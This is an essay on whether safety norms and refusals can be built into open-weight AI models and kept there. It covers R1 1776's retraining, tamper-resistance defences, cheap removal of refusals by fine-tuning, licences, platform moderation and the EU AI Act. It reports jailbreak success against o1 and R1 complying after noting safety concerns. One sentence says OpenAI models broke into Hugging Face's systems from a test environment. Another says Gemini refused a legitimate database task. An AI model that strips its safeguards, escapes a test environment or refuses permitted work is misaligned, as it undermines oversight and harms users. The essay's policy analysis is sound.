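In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers. On topics the Chinese government censors, R1 often declined to answer or repeated the official position. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek had a legal reason to train it that way.

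A month later Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search service, published a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Its staff worked with experts to list about 300 censored topics and collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. One of Perplexity's examples was a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. The original model stated Chinese policy on Taiwan, while the new one discussed the share price. Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples and reported that it now answered questions on the censored topics and still reasoned as well as the original.

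Perplexity had rejected DeepSeek's script and written its own. Its experts chose which topics to correct, and its training data determined which answers counted as factual. Most people outside the Chinese government would probably prefer the new answers. But the same technique, with censored answers in the training data instead, would have made the model more compliant with censorship.

The company's script was also somewhat fragile. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for topics that it still avoided. The censorship remained absent in the uncompressed version, but some of it returned after compression. Many people run models only in compressed form, so some may have had a model that behaved more like DeepSeek's than Perplexity intended.

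R1 1776 illustrates a problem with making refusals survive retraining. If DeepSeek had been able to protect its refusals in general, it would have protected those about Tiananmen Square as well as those about nerve gas. Tamper resistance gives more control to whoever trains the model first, which may be a company acting under a censorship law. Weidmann and Perplexity both depend on being able to overrule the first developer, though they have little else in common.

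### Norms with wider support

Some refusals are less arbitrary than others, because some norms are more widely accepted. Nearly every state has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, but no similar treaty covers horror fiction, insults, or what one may say about Taiwan. So a developer who builds in a refusal to help with a nerve agent is imposing much less of a private opinion than one who builds in a refusal to write a sex scene.

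The word "safety" hides this difference. Zajko points out that companies use it for norms about bomb-making, erotic content and stereotyped gender roles. A company can then use the authority of the bomb-making norm to justify the other two, and opponents of those two can dismiss all three as censorship.

The reply has limits. People can agree that nobody should build a biological weapon and still disagree about which questions a virologist may ask. In the survey for Apertus, Swiss respondents overwhelmingly endorsed an article on preventing harm, but it stated a general principle, and they did not rule on particular requests. Some people also share the norm but doubt that it belongs in a model. Members of r/LocalLLaMA tended to think that bad actors would exist with or without open models, and that restricting the models would therefore achieve little.

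Most removal methods are also indiscriminate. Different kinds of refusal share a common core inside a model, so a method that suppresses the core tends to weaken many of them at once. A novelist who downloads an uncensored model to write a murder scene may get one that also answers questions about explosives. She didn't ask for that and may well agree with the norm against it, but the only available version that would write her scene had lost both norms.

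### Users as makers

One tradition in the history of technology holds that users help decide what a product is. Oudshoorn and Pinch's collection *How Users Matter* (2003) describes people who modify, redesign and resist technologies as well as consume them, and its editors hold that no technology has a single correct use. AI developers, by contrast, tend to speak of altered models as misused products.

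Kline and Pinch gave a well-known example in *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (1996), a study of cars in the rural United States. Many farmers hated the first cars, which frightened horses and damaged roads, and some blocked or dug up roads to keep motorists out. Later they bought cars, especially Ford's Model T. A farmer could jack up the back of the car and run a belt from a wheel to drive a corn sheller, a saw or a washing machine. Some turned their cars into tractors, and companies began to sell kits to do this. The practice faded once farmers could buy tractors and trucks and connect their houses to the electricity grid.

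Lee and colleagues found something similar on r/LocalLLaMA. One member had trained a model but couldn't afford to make larger versions, so others donated computing power and trained them. Another member started a more stable variant of a popular program for running models because frequent changes to the original kept breaking people's setups. Someone who shared a personal voice assistant later published its code because readers were so interested. No company had planned these projects. Venice.ai's commission resembles the trade in tractor kits, in which businesses sold what users had first worked out for themselves.

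Ford hadn't designed the Model T to stop anyone from shelling corn, however, so the farmers who used it that way added a use without removing a safeguard like a model's refusals. Much of the work on open-weight models also adds something, such as a language, a medical vocabulary or a way of running on cheaper equipment. The history of the rural car is a good argument for leaving room for such work, but a much weaker one for removing a particular protection.

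### What rigidity costs

De Laet and Mol made the best-known case for adaptable objects in *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump* (2000), which describes a hand pump for village wells. The pump descends from a 1930s design that Peter Morgan and others in Zimbabwe improved in the 1980s. Villagers helped drill the well and install the pump, then looked after it. Pumps kept giving water after losing some of their bolts, and people replaced broken parts with whatever worked. Morgan did not patent the pump and played down his own role.

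De Laet and Mol call the pump *fluid* because it has no sharp boundary between working and not working. It may still deliver water that is no longer clean, or serve a few households instead of the whole village it was meant for. They argue that an adaptable object like this can spread further than a rigid one. Akrich's lighting kit is an obvious contrast, since its makers sealed it to keep users from altering it. But the Zimbabwean government also supported the pump, so its adaptability doesn't fully explain its spread.

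The pump wasn't adaptable in every respect. Villagers could do without a bolt much more easily than without the concrete around the top of the well, which kept out dirty surface water. A village that neglected the concrete could lose the health benefit even while the pump still worked. The villagers wanted clean water as much as Morgan did, so he had no reason to defend the pump against them.

A developer could aim for a similar division in a model, keeping a few parts firm and letting users change much of the rest. Existing defences divide it differently. SpecDef blocks harmless as well as harmful retraining, so a village school couldn't teach a protected model the local language. TAR makes a model less capable even before anyone adapts it. However, the 2024 paper that introduced RepNoise reported that protected models could still learn harmless tasks, although the protection later proved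 unreliable.

Researchers have measured this kind of loss much less often than resistance to attack. A fair test would retrain each protected model and an unprotected one for jobs that people actually want, such as translation or customer service, and compare the results. A small average loss could also hide a large one for a language with few speakers. These speakers depend most on retraining because no developer has adapted a model to their language.

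Data filtering comes closer to the division in the bush pump, because it leaves a model as easy to retrain as any other. A developer could leave out knowledge that is mainly useful for mass-casualty weapons, and let users loosen refusals about fiction, politics or sex. The virologist would still lack the filtered knowledge, and filtering can do little about fraud or harassment. But the part of the model that is hardest to change would then protect the norm with the widest support, and users who disagree with the developer about a love scene could change how the model handles it without removing that protection.

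## Do rules and institutions around the model hold norms in place?

Developers can't filter fraud or harassment out of the pretraining data, and anyone with the weights can train away a refusal to help with them. Norms against both therefore need support from outside the weights. Monteiro and Hanseth's view that an inscription's strength depends on the whole arrangement around it gives some reason for hope. So does the seat belt, which most Americans wore only after states made it law. But police can see an unfastened belt, and the electricity company in Abobo had meters to record use. A licence, platform rule or law on AI models likewise depends on somebody who can detect violations and has a reason to act on them.

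### Licences that don't travel

Many developers release open weights under a licence that forbids uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. Retraining the model can't remove these terms, because they apply to the person using it and not to the model itself. But most people use a model through somebody else's software and may never see the terms.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often the terms reach that software. They gathered data on 1.6 million models from Hugging Face, picked out 9,112 popular ones, and found 136,375 code repositories on GitHub that ran at least one of them. In 35.5 percent of the links between a model and an application, the application's licence conflicted with the model's. Licences with use restrictions carried over least often. Only 0.4 percent of the applications built on such a model had a licence of the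 same kind, and nearly all the others had a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software.

The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under the European Union's table of compatible licences the rate is 3.2 percent, and under a table from an earlier study it is 1.1 percent. Both tables were made for ordinary software and leave out use restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues count the loss of a restriction as a violation because the licences commonly require applications to pass the terms on. Lawyers might disagree about whether an application that only fetches a model from Hugging Face has to pass them on. The figures also don't show whether anyone used the software in a way that a dropped restriction prohibited, such as for surveillance.

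*Don't Trust the Label*, a follow-up by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Use restrictions can usefully be compared with *copyleft*, an older kind of software licence under which people who build on a work must share the result on the same terms. The table gives the share of links at which each kind of licence survived.

| Kind of licence | From dataset to model | From model to application |
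|---|---|---|
| AI licence with use restrictions | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| Copyleft | 0.9% | 39.0% |

Each kind of licence survives best among people who are used to it. Model makers know AI licences, and application developers know copyleft. For decades, companies have had software tools that alert them to copyleft obligations, but no such tool tracks use restrictions from a model into an application. The licence for StarCoder, a code-writing model, includes use restrictions. Of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and declare a licence, 314 have dropped those restrictions.

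This is fairly good evidence for the STS claim, since both kinds of licence are only text and they differ mainly in what surrounds them. Some of the copyleft matches may be coincidence, because developers also choose copyleft for their own reasons. But in the 2025 study, copyleft made up 6.3 percent of all application licences and 25.3 percent of licences for applications built on copyleft models, so coincidence probably doesn't explain all the matches.

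Somebody also has to pursue breaches. Rights holders did so with Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under a permissive licence. The Danish Rights Alliance forced its withdrawal in 2023, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The rights holders had a financial claim and could find their titles in a public dataset. A developer who forbids the use of a model for surveillance usually loses nothing when a stranger uses it that way, and has no way to find out.

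### Rules on the hosting platform

Hugging Face can see more than a licensor can. It stores the model files and their descriptions. It also runs *Spaces*, web pages where visitors can try a tool without downloading anything, so the requests and replies pass through its machines. Its policies prohibit sexual pictures of people who haven't agreed to them.

In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested whether the rule has any effect. Its researchers asked nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, in plain words, to undress the woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. The researchers also set up their own Spaces and recorded what visitors asked for. Of these requests, 73 percent were sexual, and most of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. In 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, that person was a minor. Only 3 percent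 of the Spaces they audited showed any sign of checking the output.

The visitors to a few experimental pages may not be typical, but the lack of checks doesn't depend on who visits. The platform also had a way to check. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a technical note by Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), describes a prototype that tests Spaces automatically. It checks whether the person in the output is still recognisable from the original photograph, because flagging nudity alone would also catch explicit pictures made with consent. The prototype found Spaces that could produce explicit pictures of a recognisable person. It would help less with files that people download and run elsewhere.

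Platforms do remove models under outside pressure. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to recreate real people after pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That count covers only the reuploaded models, so it doesn't measure how many disappeared for good or how many people lost track of them. When a journalist working on Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* sent Hugging Face links to models that broke its rules, the company removed only some of them.

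### Keeping the model on the server

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revise every copy. It can postpone this loss of control by releasing the model in stages. People first use the model through an interface, while the developer watches for unexpected uses and revises the safeguards, or the decision to publish, before anyone can download the weights. Casper and colleagues still count staged deployment among the field's open technical problems. People can't edit the weights through an interface, so the trial period reveals more about ordinary use than about what people who modify the model will do later.

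If the model stays on the server, the provider keeps that power. According to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse the kind of request that seven of the nine Hugging Face models fulfilled. The refusals could come from training, filters or both, but it makes no difference to the user.

But hosting upholds a norm only if the provider wants to enforce it. In late 2025 the social network X put an image-editing feature of Grok, a hosted chatbot, into its main interface. Within days, Grok had produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images of adults and children, according to the Applied Social Media Lab (2026) at Harvard. Users did not have to retrain the model or hide from the provider. The company held all the controls that a developer of open weights gives up, but hosting also put the tool in front of a vast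 number of people who would never have downloaded a model.

### Who has duties under the AI Act

If providers don't act voluntarily, the law can require them to. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mainly applies to *providers*, who put a model or a finished system on the market, and *deployers*, who use a system. It has special rules for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

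The Act still applies to providers that publish a model's weights. The marketing news site PPC Land explains that they may be exempt from some duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model without commercial restrictions. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, and may lose it if it collects personal data from people in return for access. Models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk don't qualify. Their providers have to assess and reduce those risks, which include threats to safety and fundamental rights, whether or not they publish the weights.

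Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens. Because compute grows with the number of tokens, reaching the one-third threshold would take about 180 billion tokens of retraining. They used 305 million, about 600 times fewer, to try to restore the filtered knowledge. By the usual estimate, these models are too small to count as general-purpose, but the proportions would be similar for larger ones. Removing refusals takes even less retraining, with as few as ten examples sufficing in one early case.

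Almost nobody who strips a model of its refusals legally becomes its provider, because the computing threshold is so high. The high threshold is sensible in that a school that teaches a model its local language shouldn't have to document it like a large company. But the amount of computing someone uses to modify a model is a poor guide to how much of its existing training they have undone.

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also demand documents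 and order a provider to fix a problem.

Its view of what happens inside companies is limited, though. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. There are now channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on a model.

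The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). National authorities, which handle much of the rest of the Act, were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

The strongest of these powers is also weaker against an open-weight model. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, and platforms may then stop offering it, but the order doesn't delete the copies people already have. The power works best as a threat before release, when a provider with a large turnover can still benefit from adding safeguards or delaying release.

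### A ban on a product and its use

The newest European rule takes another route by restricting which AI systems providers put on the market and what people do with them. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, along with systems that make child sexual abuse material. Journalists usually call it the ban on "nudification" apps. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to generate such images.

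A provider breaks the rule if the system is meant to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. The preamble suggests refusal training and data cleaning alongside output filters, usage restrictions and systems for detecting abuse. A provider may therefore build the norm into the weights, but this isn't enough under the law if the finished product still fails.

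The rule also limits how much tampering a provider has to plan for. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the condition that the forbidden result must be possible "without requiring significant technical modification". It is unclear whether fine-tuning on ten examples counts as significant, since it changes the weights but can cost less than a cup of coffee. Someone who downloads a version that another person has altered modifies nothing. The person who offers that version as a tool for undressing people would probably count as a provider too, if an authority could find them. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so some of this may become clearer. For providers who release weights openly, the preamble requires only corrections that are reasonable given how they released the system.

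Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, whether or not they had to get around a safeguard. The Act's definition of a deployer, as adopted in 2024, also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so making these pictures at home is probably a matter for criminal law.

A legal rule can make a distinction here that a developer can't build into the weights. Whether the ban applies depends on consent, which a filter can't detect from a training image. Under the preamble, anyone who offers a tool for making intimate images is expected to have a reliable way of collecting that consent. The ban also doesn't cover cartoonish bodies or nudes that don't depict an identifiable person, which a broad filter on training data would have removed too.

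Enforcement began with the companies through which people find these tools. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the first day, under a separate law on online platforms. It says app stores are often the main way to reach the apps. Fines for breaking the ban go up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A small firm with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000, which may not deter it if it expects to earn more than that before being caught. The ban is too new for there to be any evidence of its effect.

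### Norms at the border

Governments have aims for open-weight models besides preventing abuse. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen see a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. A government can check what its contractors use, so this exclusion could work where a licence doesn't. But it is based on a model's origin, and a company can retrain a Chinese model to follow other norms, as Perplexity did with R1 1776.

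China's draft rules of 16 October 2026 would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of restricted models abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public through open-source releases is exempt. The drafters may want to protect Chinese companies' standing among open-source developers, but the exemption is also realistic, because export controls can't stop a model from leaving the country once its files are on other people's computers.

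### The person at home and the trade around them

None of these measures reaches someone who already has an altered model and runs it on their own machine, because no licensor, platform or regulator sees the requests. Few norms have more support from police, courts and the public than the one against child sexual abuse material, yet Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic versions of it. We don't know how much more of this material there would be without the law, but the law clearly hasn't kept the norm in the models.

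People who favour regulating the surrounding businesses reply that most users instead search for a service, see an advertisement or install an app, then pay somebody. They conclude that the regulator's best target is the supplier, much as the EPA went after the sellers of delete tunes and used the sellers' invoices to find the trucks.

Indicator, a publication on digital deception, tracks nudification websites, and the ten most popular had more than 10 million visits in October 2025. Indicator attributes the steady traffic partly to technology companies that continue to serve these sites. Meta alone had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools since 10 September. The Harvard lab cites a 2025 study in which Google, Yahoo and Bing each led to such a tool within the first 20 results.

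Cutting off the suppliers is less certain to work, since the trade can move, as the models from Civitai did. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found most of the harm on small and often offshore sites, while the EU's strictest duties for platforms apply only to the largest. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, and for 22 they found pages that linked to a nudification tool next to the member's biography or portrait. Search engines still listed records for 26 members from domains that had already gone offline, some of which authorities had seized.

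Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop domains that the authorities have seized, and want duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. They would also extend the ban to the misuse of open-weight models. The United States and the United Kingdom already require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but the EU has no fixed deadline. Another drawback of removal is that somebody, usually the victim, has to find the image first.

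The strength of the reply depends on the harm. A person who wants a fake nude of a colleague probably wants it quickly and may give up if no shop, search result or advertisement leads to a tool. Each person who gives up may mean one fewer victim, so a measure that stops most users is valuable even if the determined ones get through. A group trying to make a pathogen needs only one working copy of a model and has no use for an app store, so it matters far more whether the model learned the relevant knowledge in the first place.

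## Where does the comparison with artifacts fail?

A modified model can be copied and shared, and this difference from older artifacts changes the answer most. When Latour imagines having his mechanic unlink the seat belt from the ignition, he notes that there is now "at least one car" that moves with its driver unbelted. The mechanic has altered only that car, whereas someone who retrains a model and uploads the result has made the change for everyone who wants it.

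### One removal, a million users

Suppose a million people want to get rid of a safeguard, and removing it once costs $1,000. Truck owners each have to pay for their own removal. With a model, one person pays, and everyone else spends perhaps a dollar's worth of time and bandwidth on finding and downloading the altered copy. The average cost to each user is then

$$\text{truck: } C = R \qquad\qquad \text{model: } C = \frac{R}{N} + d$$

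- $R$ is the cost of removing the safeguard once, here $1,000.
- $N$ is the number of people who end up with the altered version, here a million.
- $d$ is what each of them spends to find and download it, here $1.

| | Trucks | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1 billion | $1,001,000 |
| Average per user | $1,000 | about $1 |
| Total if one removal costs 1,000 times as much | $1 trillion | $2 million |
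| Average per user in that case | $1 million | $2 |

Nobody would pay a million dollars to alter a pickup, so the stronger safeguard would leave almost every truck unaltered. The same improvement costs each user of the model one more dollar. A truck's designers need to make removal cost more than it is worth to a typical owner, but a model's developer has to make it cost more than it is worth to the person or group in the world that most wants it, which may be a company with customers waiting, as Venice.ai was.

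Under this formula, a developer who makes the safeguard tougher has to add a million dollars to the cost of removal to raise the average cost per user by one dollar. A platform that takes down altered copies, or a search engine that stops listing them, instead raises $d$, the cost to each user of finding a copy. If finding one took $50 worth of effort, the total across all users would be about $50 million. This helps explain why weak institutions can still matter when a model's built-in safeguards are easy to remove.

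Trucks and models differ less sharply than the table suggests. A delete tune is software too, and truck owners could share one much more freely if sellers hadn't locked each tune to a single vehicle, though somebody would still have to install it in every truck. Sharing models also has drawbacks, since each new model needs a new removal and people who download an altered copy have to trust a stranger's file. Companies that weaken a model's refusals by accident don't share anything, so each accident affects only one company's model, just as each installation affects only one truck.

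### No recall, and no part to seal

When the electricity company in Abidjan learned that people could stop its "Russian" meters with a few taps, it sent crews to replace them. A developer who discovers a similar weakness in an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot replace the copies people already have, so the weakness stays in every old copy that people keep.

Like the developer of a released model, makers of ordinary goods often can't recall every unit, but their goods wear out. A pickup without emission controls eventually goes to the scrapyard. A model file works as well in ten years as on the day of its release, though people may lose interest in it once better models exist. Its safeguards therefore have to withstand attacks invented after the developer's tests.

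Developers' inability to recall a released model also protects users. A provider can change a hosted model without notice and break its users' work, but it can't do that to a copy they have downloaded. A government that wanted to restore the censorship that R1 1776 removed from DeepSeek's R1 couldn't reach the copies on people's machines. If developers could repair every copy remotely, they could also impose a norm that users had good reason to reject.

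The seat-belt interlock was a separate device, which engineers could enclose and an inspector could test. A model's refusals and abilities are both in its weights, though they can be separated, since people often remove the refusals and usually keep a capable model. The developer can't seal off the refusals, because anyone who has the file can change every number in it. This would be true even if all the refusals depended on one small group of weights.

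Storing a model's refusals and capabilities in the same weights makes accidental damage more likely. In principle, it could also protect the refusals, if removing them always ruined the model. The self-destruction defences are designed to make this happen, but have had limited success so far.

Separation is more useful to a developer who wants to leave something out of a released model. Jin and colleagues gathered hazardous knowledge into added subnetworks and then deleted them. A developer who deletes the subnetworks before release doesn't have to seal them.

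### A hinge or a porter?

An automatic door-closer works the same way whatever a visitor's reasons for coming. Latour writes that it will take care of the door whether visitors are "polite or rude, quick or slow, friends or foes". A model's task is more like a porter's, because it has to infer from a person's words what they want, and sometimes a chemistry teacher and a poisoner will type the same sentence.

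Latour uses verb tense to distinguish a hinge, which a carpenter installs once, from a porter, who needs discipline every day. People speak of hinges in the past perfect ("once hinges had been installed") and of the porter in the present ("when the groom is at his post"). Training a porter is hardly distinct from keeping him at work, and only the habits the employer has managed to instil carry over from one day to the next.

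A released model has to respond to people, as a porter does, but its developer must do all the work beforehand, as with a hinge. After release, the model has only its trained habits, and the developer can't notice a lapse and correct it, as they still can with a hosted model. Neither kind of model gets bored or falls asleep, so in that respect both improve on Latour's underpaid porter. But every copy of a model has the same habits, so a wording that gets past one copy will probably get past the others, whereas a swindler who has fooled one hotel's porter must start again at the next hotel.

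Crude refusals resemble the door with the strong spring, which is safe only for visitors who know how it closes. Users have to find wording that doesn't trigger a refusal, which favours people with practice and fluent English over a nurse with one urgent question.

### Two norms at once

Porters sometimes have to choose between rules, for instance when a guest without a key has an urgent reason to get in. Developers usually train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms conflict when someone gives an apparently good reason for a harmful request. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that language models handle such conflicts badly and that current training can't fix this.

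Millière's human example is an employee who gets a call from someone claiming to be a colleague who is locked out of some files shortly before a deadline. The employee ought to help colleagues and to follow security procedures. Many people give in, but a person can also stop and ask what might go wrong, whether there is a safer way to help, and what the organisation's policy is. According to Millière, ordinary preference training gives a model no equivalent of this step. The model has learned tendencies to respond in certain ways to particular kinds of request, and if a request triggers two conflicting tendencies, its wording and framing determine which one the model follows.

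Millière calls this training shallow because it mainly changes a reply's opening words and because, in his view, it teaches the model a collection of responses but no general way to weigh one norm against another. He thinks developers who add examples for each newly discovered trick will therefore always be one step behind.

Millière argues that even the reasoning models of early 2025, which write out their reasoning before they answer, fell short of real deliberation about norms. He says such deliberation requires a system, at minimum, to notice a conflict between norms, judge how much each norm matters in the situation, settle the conflict on principle, and then behave accordingly. When he tested one of these models, DeepSeek's R1, it sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning and then complied anyway. In other cases it refused, but its reasoning already contained some of the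 material it was refusing to provide.

One objection is that people fall for the same tricks. Millière replies that they do so mainly when they are hurried or overloaded, or don't notice the conflict, and that training helps. But people may also look more resilient than they are because an impostor gets so few attempts. An employee who has caught one false caller will be suspicious of the next. Someone trying to manipulate a downloaded model can start a thousand fresh conversations, with no memory carried over from one to the next. Part of the difference that Millière attributes to a missing capacity may therefore come from the number of attempts and the lack of memory between them.

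Millière's forecast has also held up less well than his diagnosis. He wrote that adequate alignment was unlikely in the near future, though he saw promise in OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it replies. In a test using the most effective attack techniques, 28 percent of attacks still succeeded against OpenAI's o1, which was trained this way. Since then, Kutasov et al. and Li et al. have greatly reduced misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations by teaching models the reasons behind their norms. Those results support Millière's view of what was missing and suggest that developers can supply at least some of it.

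Better judgement would make an open-weight model harder to manipulate through prompts, but that judgement would also be in the weights, and whoever holds them could train it away. Millière argues that withholding weights prevents less misuse than companies imply, since an attacker can get past a hosted model's safeguards with words alone. This is a fair point, but a provider that discovers a successful attack on its hosted model can respond to it, whereas it can't restore refusals that someone has removed from their own copy of an open-weight model.

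The same difference affects Millière's objection to erasing dangerous knowledge. He calls this approach insufficient and possibly counterproductive, because the knowledge has good uses and a model may need to understand chemistry to recognise a dangerous chemistry request. His objection is strong when the provider controls the model and can preserve its judgement, but weaker when anyone can retrain the model, because someone who trains away that judgement can still use the model's knowledge of chemistry.

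### Intended, embodied and realized values

Philosophers of technology have tried to define what it means for an artifact to contain a norm or value. One of them, van de Poel, argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that AI systems are harder to control than older technologies and more prone to unintended consequences because they learn and evolve. A downloaded language model doesn't fit this description very well, since its weights change only when somebody changes them, but he also makes a distinction that fits it closely.

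An *intended* value is one that designers aim for. A thing *embodies* a value if they designed it for that value and, because of that design, using it properly promotes the value. A *realized* value is one that comes about in practice. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody its user's well-being, although its makers intended it to. A bread knife doesn't embody killing, even if someone kills with it, because nobody designed it for that.

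These definitions separate two failures that look the same when a model's refusals are tested. Someone who deliberately retrains a model to help with fraud departs from its proper use, so the released model may have embodied the norm even though the norm wasn't realized in this case. But developers invite customers to fine-tune open-weight models, so ordinary fine-tuning is proper use. If it weakens the model's refusals, the model resembles the pacemaker, and its developer never fully embodied the norm in it. By this standard, accidental loss reflects worse on the design than deliberate removal does, though it attracts less attention.

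In Van de Poel's account, users can also become designers. If they work out a new way of using an artifact and pass it on to others, they have redesigned it, and the new version can embody different values. Perplexity did this with R1 1776, and so do people who publish uncensored models with a description of their purpose. Their versions can't be judged only by how far they depart from the original developer's intentions.

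The definitions don't measure how much effort it takes to undo a design, so they can't replace a graded test that does. They do help specify what that test should count as ordinary use.

### Is language passive material?

Talk of embodying or inscribing a norm suggests that a designer puts it into some material. Buono (2026), in *Domesticating robots, domesticating language*, criticises engineers for thinking about language this way. He calls their view *hylomorphic*, after Aristotle's account of objects as matter given a form. On this view, language is passive material that norms about good communication shape from outside.

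Buono did fieldwork in a robotics laboratory that connected GPT-4, a hosted model, to a service robot in 2023. In the first trials, the robot found some candies in a mock kitchen. When asked for snacks, it headed for a bowl of fruit, and its flexibility delighted the researchers. Then a doctoral student asked it to grab a coffee mug, and it answered, "Why don't you pick it yourself?" Everyone laughed. The student rebooted the system, the robot never objected again, and the laboratory attributed the reply to noise.

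One of the professors agreed with Buono that the reply made sense, since the people in the room may have been standing closer to the mug. But the professor said a response also had to suit the task they were building the robot for. Buono concludes that the researchers welcomed surprises only as long as humans gave the orders and the robot carried them out. He leaves open whether the model inferred anything about the situation.

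This is weak evidence about how engineers think, and weaker still about open-weight models. The robot gave the reply once, and people building a machine to fetch things have a sensible reason to discard it. The episode is still useful for thinking about refusals, because developers train models to decline some requests. Whether a refusal counts as noise, like the robot's refusal to fetch a mug, or as a safeguard, like a model's refusal to describe a weapon, depends on what the designers wanted. Models can also refuse when their designers don't want them to, as Gemini did when asked to update a database query about wildlife crime.

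Technical findings support part of Buono's criticism. Refusal training mostly strengthens a pattern that the base model has already learned from ordinary text, so the developer isn't imposing a form on blank material. Ji and colleagues' evidence that models tend to revert towards their pretraining also suggests that the material isn't passive.

Developers have good reason to settle some norms in advance rather than leave people and machines to work them out as they go along. How a model should respond to a request for help with a nerve agent is one example. Buono values the conflicts and misunderstandings through which people arrive at shared meanings, and this process has many advantages for everyday questions, such as who fetches the coffee.

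### The bridges on Long Island

Some STS scholars also doubt that anyone can infer a designer's purposes, or a design's effects, from an object. They have argued about this mostly through one example, which *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) made famous. About two hundred overpasses on Long Island are unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, supposedly had them built that way to keep buses off his parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would then have had trouble reaching Jones Beach.

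Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found that it rested on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who had measured a bridge. Joerges also found a simpler reason why buses didn't use the parkways, which is that almost all American parkways excluded commercial traffic, including buses. The bridges therefore kept out little additional traffic. People could also reach the island's beaches by other roads.

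Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper responded in the same issue of the journal with *Do Artefacts Have Ambivalence?* They had a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. On a mailing list for historians of computing, Berry (2015) quotes their remark that they had thought of publishing it alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But they didn't believe that the timetable, or anything else, could settle what the bridges meant. They called the story an urban legend that would keep changing as people retold it, and they complained that Joerges was still arguing about Moses's intentions. Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999) that those intentions played no significant part in his argument. He objected to the idea that a thing's power lies in its material form.

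Later evidence hasn't settled whether Moses had a racist motive for building the bridges low. City Journal describes a 1937 schedule with several daily bus routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. But Thomas Campanella, a professor at Cornell, compared the overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on similar roads in Westchester County and found that Moses's were lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives Campanella's average for the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, or just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. That fits the engineer's account, but City Journal points out that the height alone doesn't prove a racist motive. If buses were running to the beach, the bridges didn't keep all their passengers away, whatever Moses wanted.

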